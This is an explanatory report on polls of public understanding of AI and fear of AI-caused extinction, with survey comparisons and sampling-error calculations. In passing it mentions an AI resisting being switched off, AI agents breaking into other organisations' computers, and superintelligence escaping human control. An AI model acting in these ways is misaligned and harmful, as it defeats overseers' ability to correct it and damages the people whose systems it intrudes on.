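Young people were far ahead in awareness, confidence and vocabulary, but not in quiz scores. People aged 55 and over, who make up roughly two-fifths of American adults, were slightly overrepresented among high scorers. Using chatbots may teach people product names but not what the technology can do. High scorers used AI about as often as everyone else, which fits that explanation.

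Self-ratings also exaggerate the difference between men and women. In YouGov's 2025 poll, 68 percent of men but only 44 percent of women said they understood the issues surrounding AI at least a fair amount. Yet men made up just 52 percent of the top group in the quiz a few weeks later. The surveys asked about different things, but much of the gap in self-ratings is probably due to men being more confident.

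### What comes to mind when people hear "AI"

Pew also asked people, for the first time, which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. They answered in their own words, and researchers sorted the answers into categories.

| First thing that comes to mind | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Chatbots, in general or by brand | 29% |
| Robots and science fiction, such as *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey* | 8% |
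| Images and videos | 7% |
| Generative AI and large language models | 6% |
| The internet or technology in general, such as computers or phones | 4% |
| A negative view of AI | 4% |
| Search engines | 3% |

These categories add up to 61 percent. The rest gave answers too rare for Pew to list, or presumably gave none.

Pew Research Center published the results under the heading "What do Americans think AI is?", but the answers show what people think of first, not everything they understand AI to be. These first associations may affect how people take a warning. Evan Hubinger warned about superintelligence, but a reader who thinks first of ChatGPT may find it absurd that "AI could kill us all". A reader who thinks of *The Terminator* may imagine robot soldiers, although the emergency that Dario Amodei described involved a network of hijacked computers. Nobody seems to have asked people what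 they picture when they read such a warning.

To learn how people picture AI, YouGov asked them to rank five creatures from most to least "AI-like". Ants came first most often, and YouGov inferred that the public thinks of AI more as a network than as a single clever being. But only 25 percent put ants first, and random answers would have given each creature 20 percent. Respondents agreed more about the least AI-like creature, with half ranking llamas last.

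### Whether people have heard of AGI

There is little evidence on what the public knows about advanced AI, as Biały and colleagues' review of research on public attitudes suggested. No published survey seems to test whether Americans have heard of AGI or can distinguish it from present AI or from superintelligence.

Pollsters usually explain unfamiliar terms. Jones and Skiena (2024), in *Attitudes Toward Artificial General Intelligence*, compared surveys of American adults from 2021 and 2023, with nearly 500 people in each. They described a computer system able to perform any intellectual task that a person can, and asked whether it was possible, whether anyone should build it and whether it should have human rights. Agreement that it was possible grew between the two surveys. Someone who had never heard of AGI could answer every question, so the surveys measured opinions of the system described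 rather than familiarity with AGI.

Bryson Gillette's survey did not use the term "AGI". Respondents read a description of "Expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and later one of "Superhuman AI", which far exceeds the best people at virtually all mental tasks. These are close to AGI and superintelligence, but the descriptions also contained claims that could influence the answers. Expert-level AI would "independently pursue complex goals", which excludes a system that matches experts but only follows instructions. The description of Superhuman AI mentioned "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", and included the claim that many AI researchers thought it could follow Expert-level AI within months or even weeks.

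Few respondents thought that Expert-level AI would quickly lead to Superhuman AI, despite the sentence about researchers, so they did not simply adopt what they read. Seventy-five percent expected somebody to develop Expert-level AI, and 67 percent expected the same of Superhuman AI. People can therefore tell the two apart once somebody has explained them, but the survey can't show how many could do so beforehand. A pollster could measure the influence of the descriptions by removing the sentences about benefits and risks for a random half of respondents.

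Asking about a term without defining it is also a problem, because people will give opinions on things they know nothing about. In an experiment published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in Cincinnati about repealing a fictitious law, the Public Affairs Act of 1975, and about a third gave an opinion.

News reports can also blur a pollster's distinction between terms. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* described a YouGov poll question about delaying "super intelligence", then said the question was specifically about artificial general intelligence. The federal government now calls all AI "Super Intelligence", which makes a question that doesn't define the term even harder to interpret.

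Pollsters could properly test familiarity with terms for advanced AI at little cost. They could ask whether people had heard of AGI, superintelligence and an invented term such as "recursive network intelligence", and use the answers about the invented term to estimate how many people falsely claim familiarity. They could then ask those who claimed to know AGI to explain it in a sentence, before giving any definition. The explanations would be hard to score because OpenAI and Google DeepMind define AGI differently, but researchers could at least count how many people thought it was another name for ChatGPT.

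### Pictures of how AI works

A poll can count how many people expect harm from AI, but rarely shows what picture of the technology led them to expect it. *Method, Mind, and Morality* offers a way to describe such pictures. Its three authors interviewed 44 people who work with AI, 13 of them in both 2021 and 2023, and analysed about 371,000 newspaper articles and 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts. They found that people's ideas about AI divide along three debates:

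- **Method:** whether AI follows rules that experts have written, or gains its abilities from training on a huge scale.
- **Mind:** whether an AI system is a passive tool or something more like a humanlike "digital mind".
- **Morality:** how people should use AI, and especially whether to speed up its development or slow it down.

The first two debates help explain why the same warning can sound sensible to one person and silly to another. Chatbots learn most of their behaviour in training, and their makers often can't say which part of a system produced a given answer. Someone who thinks that programmers write a chatbot's rules will assume that they can fix dangerous behaviour by changing a line of code, and may wonder why alignment is difficult. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool may find it absurd that it could resist being switched off, while someone who thinks of it as a mind will find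 that easy to imagine. The second person may also assume that the AI would need to be conscious or malicious, though Sam Altman's 2015 argument didn't require it to be either.

Even the professionals, who had a median of five years in the field, had trouble keeping up with new information and explaining AI to colleagues, friends and family. They also found it hard to decide who was responsible for AI's effects on society, and to weigh competing goals. It isn't surprising that others struggle with these things too.

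The study can't show how many people hold each picture. Its interviewees came from LinkedIn events about AI, verified Twitter accounts were not typical of the population, and the texts end in mid-2024. Pollsters could still use the three debates to write better questions, such as whether engineers who find that a chatbot has given a false answer can always locate the instruction that caused it. People could answer correctly without knowing any jargon, and a wrong answer would show that they misunderstand how chatbots are built.

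### Anthropic's staff and the public

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, is the largest comparison between insiders and the public. In August 2026, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults and Anthropic surveyed 1,334 of its own staff, using mostly the same questions. In the questions about ability, respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from writing a routine email to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize.

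| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI already design, run and publish a scientific study? | About 25% say yes | About 25% say yes |
| Will it be able to by 2027? | 38% | About 90% |
| Will it be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? | 39% | 91% |
| How much of your own work will AI be able to do by 2030? | 28% on average, among workers | 75% on average |

The figures on scientific studies come from TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, and those on people's own work come from NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*.

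About a quarter of each group said that AI could already carry out a study. This is only weak agreement, because most people in each group disagreed with that quarter about what AI could already do. The similar percentages also don't show that the groups understood AI equally well, since a member of the public might have said yes after reading a sensational headline, and an Anthropic researcher after watching a model carry out a study.

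The survey makes the public look more decided than it was. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that between 12 and 21 percent of the public chose "don't know", depending on the question, and that the researchers left those answers out. Including them would lower the share of the public who expected a Nobel-level discovery from 39 percent to between 31 and 34 percent. Staff had no "don't know" option, though they could skip a question.

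Experience with AI explains part of the gap. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56 percent thought it would manage at least seven of the eight tasks by 2030, compared with 28 percent of those who had never used it and 96 percent of Anthropic's staff. Sacher and colleagues also found that 59 percent of Anthropic's staff said AI cut the time a suitable task takes to a quarter or less, compared with 26 percent of Americans who use it at work. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* adds that staff have bigger budgets for AI tools and often try models before release, while many other Americans do manual or service jobs.

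TecnoAndroid doubted that privileged access could be the main reason, because such access should also have affected the answers about the present. This objection isn't decisive, because insiders who have watched several generations of models improve may agree with everyone else about the latest model and still expect the next one to be much better.

The 91 percent figure measures what Anthropic's staff believe and doesn't establish what will happen. Selection and self-interest probably influence those beliefs too. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, and the company's value depends on others sharing that expectation.

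When Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults between 17 and 24 September, 44 percent expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, up five points from August. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jacob Coxon resigned and Amodei called for a slowdown, so the rise can't be attributed to any one of these events.

Among both the public and the staff, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each group. The two groups therefore seem to disagree less about what powerful AI would do to jobs than about how soon it will arrive.

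### When "misunderstanding" is the right word

Someone who thinks that engineers write a chatbot's answers in advance, or that Hubinger was describing the risk from today's models, has misunderstood something that anyone can check. But a person who has never heard of AGI just doesn't know a term, which lab leaders themselves use in several ways. A person who thinks that AI won't make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 has made a forecast, and even someone who understands a technology well can still make a bad forecast about it.

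Scholars of science communication use the term "deficit model" for the assumption that the public disagrees with experts because it lacks information. Pew's figures give that assumption little support. Among people who had heard a lot about AI, 39 percent expected it to affect society negatively, compared with 41 percent of those who had heard a little. Those who had heard a lot were somewhat more likely to expect a positive effect and half as likely to be unsure. Hearing more about AI may help people form an opinion without pushing most of them towards the same one.

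It is also unclear which experts the public should agree with. Pew Research Center (2025) found AI experts far more positive than the public about the technology's potential, though male experts were more optimistic than female ones. The public also appears more sceptical about progress than Anthropic's staff, but less alarmed than Hubinger. Forecasters disagree even more widely about the chance of extinction.

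Some of these disagreements will soon be easier to settle. At the end of 2027, researchers can check whether AI can run a scientific study from start to finish, as 38 percent of the public and about nine in ten of Anthropic's staff predicted. They would need to agree in advance on who judges the study and how good it has to be.

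## What polls show about fear of extinction, and how far they can be trusted

In the six weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, American pollsters published measures of the fear of extinction ranging from 33 to 73 percent. People can tell a pollster how dangerous AI seems even if they have never heard of AGI.

Pollsters asked about extinction itself in three polls. Public First ran one for Politico, and The Blaze printed the main figures. Quinnipiac University Poll ran another. ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos ran the third, and The Pulse of NH carried ABC's report on it as *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Other polls covered harm or human control more broadly. Their results appeared in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), The Straits Times' report on the Reuters/Ipsos poll, and Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing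 too fast, poll finds* (2026), on a survey by AP and the research centre NORC.

| Poll | Dates and sample | Subject of the question, as reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | Size of the risk that advanced AI will one day destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most people worry |
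| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September, 1,277 adults | Worry that AI companies have not done enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worry |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all concerned |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | Importance of the government keeping AI under human control | About 80% extremely or very important |
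| ABC/Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October, 2,545 adults | Risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% high risk |

Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac both got 73 percent, but they asked different questions. A person could easily worry that AI companies are careless about fraud or hacking without expecting anyone to die. The Straits Times headline changed "serious harm to society" to "disaster", which makes the two results even easier to confuse.

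### How 33 and 73 percent can both be right

Quinnipiac asked people how concerned they were, while the ABC poll asked how large they thought the risk was. Concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. Most parents would be concerned about a 2 percent chance that their child's operation would be fatal, but few would call that outcome likely.

Suppose that 35 people in 100 put the chance of extinction from AI at 20 percent, 40 put it at 2 percent, and 25 put it at nearly zero. If people call a 20 percent chance "high" and a 2 percent chance "low", a pollster who asks how big the risk is will report that 35 percent see a high risk. If a 2 percent chance of everyone dying is enough to make people "somewhat concerned", a pollster who asks the same 100 people how concerned they are will report that 75 percent are at least somewhat concerned. The two results differ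 even though nobody has changed their mind or contradicted themselves.

The pollsters also grouped answers differently. Quinnipiac's 73 percent combines the top two of four answers, whereas ABC's figure counts only people who chose "high risk". The strongest answers are much closer: 38 percent were very concerned in Quinnipiac's poll, 37 percent saw a significant or almost certain risk in Politico's, and 33 percent saw a high risk in ABC's. These may not be quite the same kind of people, but it is safer to say that a little over a third of Americans take the danger very seriously than to say that either 33 or 73 percent "fear extinction".

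Some of the 38 percent who said they were very concerned about human survival may have been expressing general unease about AI. In March, when Quinnipiac University Poll asked how concerned people were about AI in general, 38 percent said very and 42 percent said somewhat. Six months later, when the question was about human survival, 38 percent again said very and 35 percent said somewhat. Quinnipiac could check by asking both questions in one survey and counting how many people answer them differently.

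The answer options offered have a large effect on responses to simpler questions too. Four American polls from 2026 asked whether AI is good or bad, and two of them made it much easier to give an undecided or mixed answer. One of these is the yearly survey in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

| Poll | Harmful or negative | Good or positive | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, AI's overall effect | 39% | 9% | 52% chose "equal amounts" of harm and good |
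| Reuters/Ipsos, September, effect on society | 39% | 11% | 50% were unsure or gave no answer |
| Quinnipiac, September, effect on daily life | 53% | 34% | 13% gave no opinion |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October, effect on society | 57% | 42% | About 1% |

Support for AI was 11 percent in the Reuters/Ipsos poll and 42 percent in the ABC poll three weeks later. The gap probably comes from the different questions rather than a change in opinion. The ABC poll seems to have pushed undecided people to choose a side, and more of them chose "good" than "bad". The comparison also suggests that public opinion is less settled than a headline about a 57 percent majority implies.

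Pollsters have known about these problems since the first polls on AI and extinction in 2023. YouGov redesigned its question that year after criticism of an earlier version. It first asked how likely AI was to end humanity, then asked only people who had not called this impossible how concerned they were. It also listed AI beside eight other possible causes of extinction, and avoided asking beforehand about a pause in AI development, which might have put people in a more negative mood. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, retested earlier polls that April with 2,444 adults. It asked about the risk of extinction within 10 years and within 50. Quinnipiac's question about "future AI systems" did not make this distinction, so someone who expects trouble in 2070 and someone who shares Coxon's deadline of 2030 could both have told Quinnipiac that they were very concerned.

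### How extinction ranks against other fears

Polls produce much lower figures when they ask people to compare dangers. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 American citizens to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Sixteen percent chose robots or AI, compared with 55 percent for nuclear war, 34 percent for climate change and 26 percent for a pandemic. A volcano or tsunami ranked just below AI. Two months later, YouGov asked 1,770 adults for Yahoo News how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53 percent said somewhat or very likely.

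The same company thus measured 16 percent and 53 percent within about two months. In August, people could choose only three threats from a list that included some they had feared for much longer, while in October they could call AI dangerous without ranking it above anything else. The August answers also depended on what else was on the list. AI was chosen by 12 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans, but 56 percent of Democrats used one of their choices on climate change, compared with 12 percent of Republicans. When the ABC poll asked about each danger separately in October 2026, more Democrats than Republicans saw a high risk of extinction from AI, by 40 percent to 24 percent. Democrats may have become more afraid over those 14 months, but the change of question could also account for much of the reversal.

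In the ABC poll, extinction came last among the risks for which ABC's report gives figures.

| Possible result of AI's growth | Americans who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
| People lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

This ranks the risks by how likely people think they are, not by how much people care about them. AI agents had already broken into other organisations' computers that summer, so it is unsurprising that hacking scored higher than extinction. It is more surprising that about as many people saw a high risk of extinction as saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier (34 percent), since AI already does that for many of its users.

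People also worry more about humans who control AI than about AI acting alone. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News found the same order. Evan Hubinger's warning was about the less feared risk, superintelligence that escapes control. A respondent who is "very concerned" that AI could threaten human survival may instead be thinking of a terrorist with an engineered virus or a government with autonomous weapons. Misuse and loss of control can both be existential risks, but they call for different remedies, and the headline figure of 73 percent doesn't distinguish between them.

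SmarterArticles asked how believing that AI may destroy humanity affects people who keep using chatbots. In the Yahoo survey, 85 percent of people who had used a chatbot found it at least somewhat helpful. Fearing AI and using it aren't necessarily inconsistent, because one person giving up ChatGPT won't make superintelligence any less likely. But answering a poll requires no sacrifice, so the answers can't show how much people would give up to reduce the danger. Quinnipiac found a similar gap between general and personal fears in March, when 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs but only 30 percent of workers were concerned about their own.

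### Slowing down without stopping

Americans disagree about how likely extinction is, but most want more caution. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent called slowing AI development a good thing and 13 percent a bad thing. AP-NORC found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent about right, and 8 percent wanted it faster. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American companies should do, 47 percent chose slowing down and 30 percent chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. The combined 77 percent is compatible with the 48 percent who favoured a pause in Politico's poll, because Politico offered no option between a pause and carrying on.

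The preference for caution also changes when pollsters mention other countries. When Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose between developing AI safely and staying ahead of the rest of the world, 73 percent chose safety. But CBS News found that most people thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, even though they wanted to slow down. Someone can hold both views by hoping for an agreement that slows both countries, which is roughly what Dario Amodei proposed. But someone who just wants both safety and victory, without having thought about what either would require giving up, would give the same answers.

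Polls had found similar views before September 2026. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported in December 2025 that 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to a race. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that in July 2023, 72 percent of respondents wanted to slow AI down and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution, commissioned the 2023 poll.

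### Whether the September coverage changed opinion

Fear of extinction was also common long before Coxon's thread. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) appeared on 17 May 2023, two weeks before lab leaders signed the statement on extinction. In the July 2023 poll that Axios reported, three in four Democrats and three in four Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. These figures can't be combined with those of 2026 to show a trend, because saying AI "could threaten civilisation" is a much weaker claim than saying the risk of extinction is high. But they do show that the coverage of September 2026 did not create the fear.

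To find out whether the coverage increased fear of extinction, researchers need to ask the same question before and after it. None of the three autumn polls on extinction has earlier published results for the same wording. The nearest substitute is the Reuters/Ipsos question about whether AI is having a negative impact on society, which the pollsters first asked in March, according to The Straits Times. The share of people who said the impact was negative rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September.

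The margin of error on a change is larger than the margin on either figure, because both could be wrong. The June wave of the Reuters/Ipsos poll had 1,262 respondents and a margin of 2.8 points, according to Ipsos (2026). If the August wave was about the same size, the standard error of the change is

√(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,262 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277) ≈ 0.019,

or 1.9 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 percent margin of about 3.8 points. The true change therefore probably lay somewhere between a fall of 1 point and a rise of 7, and the poll doesn't establish that opinion moved at all. Rounding adds a little more doubt, since 36 and 39 could stand for 36.4 and 38.5, a difference of only 2.1.

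September's figure was also the highest since March, but this is weak evidence that opinion changed. If the pollsters asked the question every month, they had seven readings, and the latest would be the highest about one time in seven even if opinion never changed.

The coverage may still have had an effect. If 1 in 20 of the 69 percent who had followed the news of the proposed slowdown turned against AI because of it, the national figure would rise by about 3.5 points, close to what Reuters/Ipsos found. Polls of about 1,270 people would often miss an effect of that size. Pollsters would need around 4,000 people in each wave to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true 3-point rise. The poll results do make a national swing of 10 points or more on this question unlikely.

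The question is also a poor measure of the fear Coxon described, because it is about AI's current effects, while he and Hubinger were talking about future systems. A reader could become terrified of superintelligence in September and still say, without contradiction, that today's AI is useful.

Quinnipiac's repeated question shows no sign of a rise either. In March, 55 percent of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 53 percent in September. That difference is also well within sampling error, and the question has the same weakness, because few people would think of extinction as part of daily life.

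### Changes that came before September

Opinion had already become more negative over the previous year. According to Quinnipiac, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026. The share expecting more good fell by 4 points and the share with no opinion fell by 7, so much of the increase may have come from people who previously had no opinion. Gallup, which published its 2026 figures before the September coverage peaked, found that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 percent, returning to about its 2023 level of 40 percent.

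A comparison of autumn 2025 with autumn 2026 would include all of this earlier movement. If someone repeated the Yahoo question now and got 60 percent instead of 53, most of the 7-point rise might have happened by the spring, so it shouldn't all be credited to Coxon.

The best-designed survey series ended just before it could have been most useful. *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, compared surveys from February–March and June–July. The share of respondents who expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years fell from 42 to 39 percent. In Annenberg's full results, the 95 percent interval for that change runs from a fall of 7.2 points to a rise of 2.4.

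Annenberg also interviewed 1,241 of the same people both times, so it could measure how much each person's answer had changed. This removed the error that comes from sampling different people each time, and narrowed the interval to between a fall of 5.1 points and a rise of 2.3. If Annenberg interviews these people again, it could compare those who followed the September news with those who didn't, using both groups' summer answers as a baseline.

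### Other things that could have changed opinion

Fear of job losses is the most obvious rival explanation for a rise in negative views. Gallup found that 79 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 percent in 2025. Among people aged 18 to 29, the share rose from 62 to 75 percent, and this group's general opinion of AI also worsened the most. CBS News reported in September that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways, while views did not closely follow age or party. Neither result proves that fear of job losses causes people to dislike AI, since people who already dislike it may be more likely to believe it will destroy jobs.

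Opposition to data centres grew even faster. In Annenberg's surveys, the share of people who opposed new ones in their area rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months, far more than sampling error could explain. But the same respondents' view of AI's effect on the country did not become more negative. Anger about electricity bills and construction can therefore grow sharply without making people gloomier about AI in general, so data centres explain the September figures less well than they first appear to.

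The summer's security incidents are harder to separate from the coverage, because most people learned of them through the news, often in the same reports as Coxon's resignation. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra five days before he resigned. How much it could do might have made people who tried it more worried, even if they hadn't read any warnings.

A poll's overall result can also stay the same when groups change their views in opposite directions. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 46 percent of Americans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest in August 2026, almost the same as in late 2024. Over that period, confidence fell from 56 to 44 percent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 percent among Republicans. Something similar could have happened in September if the warnings frightened some Democrats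 and President Trump's dismissal of those warnings reassured some Republicans.

The October polls do little to settle the matter. AP-NORC's and ABC's questions about human control and extinction have no published results from before September to compare with, and no later result from the Reuters/Ipsos series on AI's impact seems to be public. At most, we can say that fear was widespread before and after September, and that any change in general views of AI over those weeks was probably small.

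### Britain and continental Europe

The British public also became somewhat more wary of AI before the September coverage. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports a survey of 2,055 adults in June 2026, in which 52 percent thought AI had more risks than benefits, up from 48 percent in October 2023. If the earlier sample was about as large, the 4-point rise is slightly more than chance would usually produce, though weighting could widen the margin of error enough to include it. The question was about risks in general rather than extinction, and the most common reason people gave for limiting their use of AI was privacy and security.

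People in continental Europe seem less hostile to AI than Americans and Britons. According to Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*, 50 percent of Americans and 46 percent of Britons said that AI already harms society, compared with 35 percent in the continental countries surveyed. But between 41 and 45 percent of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave neutral or "don't know" answers about AI's merits. Many continental Europeans may be undecided, and if so, their answers would look more like Americans' if the question had no middle option.

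Politico's September poll covered 12,407 adults in six countries, and the Russian site 72News probably misreported one of its results. The site gave figures of 50.8 percent for Britain, 50.2 for Canada, 48.3 for France, 47.7 for the United States and 45.1 for Germany as the share of people who saw a danger in AI's uncontrolled development. But the American figure matches the 48 percent who wanted a pause, not the 63 percent who saw at least a moderate risk of destruction, so the other figures probably also measure support for a pause. If so, roughly half of people in Britain, Canada and France wanted one, about the same as in the United States, although none of those three countries has an AI company as prominent as OpenAI or Anthropic.

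### Trusting the warning but not the people who give it

Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45 percent had no trust in them at all, 29 percent not much, 21 percent some and 3 percent a lot. In the 2023 poll reported by Axios, 82 percent already did not trust technology executives to regulate AI.

This is puzzling, because the same executives have given some of the best-known warnings, and most people say they share the concern. If 73 percent are concerned about human survival and 74 percent have little or no trust in the leaders, at least 47 percent must hold both views, since the two figures add up to 147.

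One explanation is that people can believe what AI leaders say without trusting them to behave well. About half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, which is twice the share who had even some trust in such leaders in Quinnipiac's poll. Distrust can also be a reason for fear, because people who think that greedy or careless companies control a powerful technology should worry more about it. Quinnipiac's finding that most people are more afraid of humans using AI than of AI acting alone fits this explanation.

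People also think the companies have mixed motives. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) asked whether AI companies were trying to encourage the use of AI for each of four purposes. Seventy-eight percent said yes to giving the companies more power, and the same share to replacing human workers. But 71 percent also said yes to making scientific and medical advances, and 68 percent to making people's tasks easier. At least 49 percent must therefore have thought that the companies wanted both power and scientific progress. Many people seem to hold a more mixed view of the companies than either critics who call the warnings pure marketing or admirers who call them pure conscience.

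Another explanation is that people got the fear from somewhere else. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom AP interviewed for its October story in the Los Angeles Times, mentioned *The Terminator*, in which robots "came back and killed everybody", and said people relate to it. His main worry, though, was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Others may have listened to scientists outside the companies. In Bryson Gillette's survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), the sources people trusted for guidance on AI safety included university researchers, international bodies, nonprofit researchers and independent technology journalists, though one in five people trusted nobody. A scientist such as Geoffrey Hinton may therefore persuade people who would ignore Amodei.

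Distrust of the companies does not lead people to trust the government instead. The ABC poll found that two-thirds of Americans thought federal regulation of AI was inadequate, but 49 percent trusted neither party to handle AI. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee the technology, 28 percent chose the industry itself, 26 percent chose state governments and 24 percent chose Congress. Respondents had to choose from a list of institutions that many of them disliked, so their choice of one is weak evidence that they trusted it.

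Pollsters could test these explanations with answers they already have. If distrust makes people more afraid, concern about human survival should be higher among Quinnipiac's respondents who have no trust in AI leaders than among those who have some. If people are afraid because they believe the leaders' warnings, concern should be higher among those who trust the leaders. Comparing the two answers would show which pattern is stronger, but not which opinion came first.
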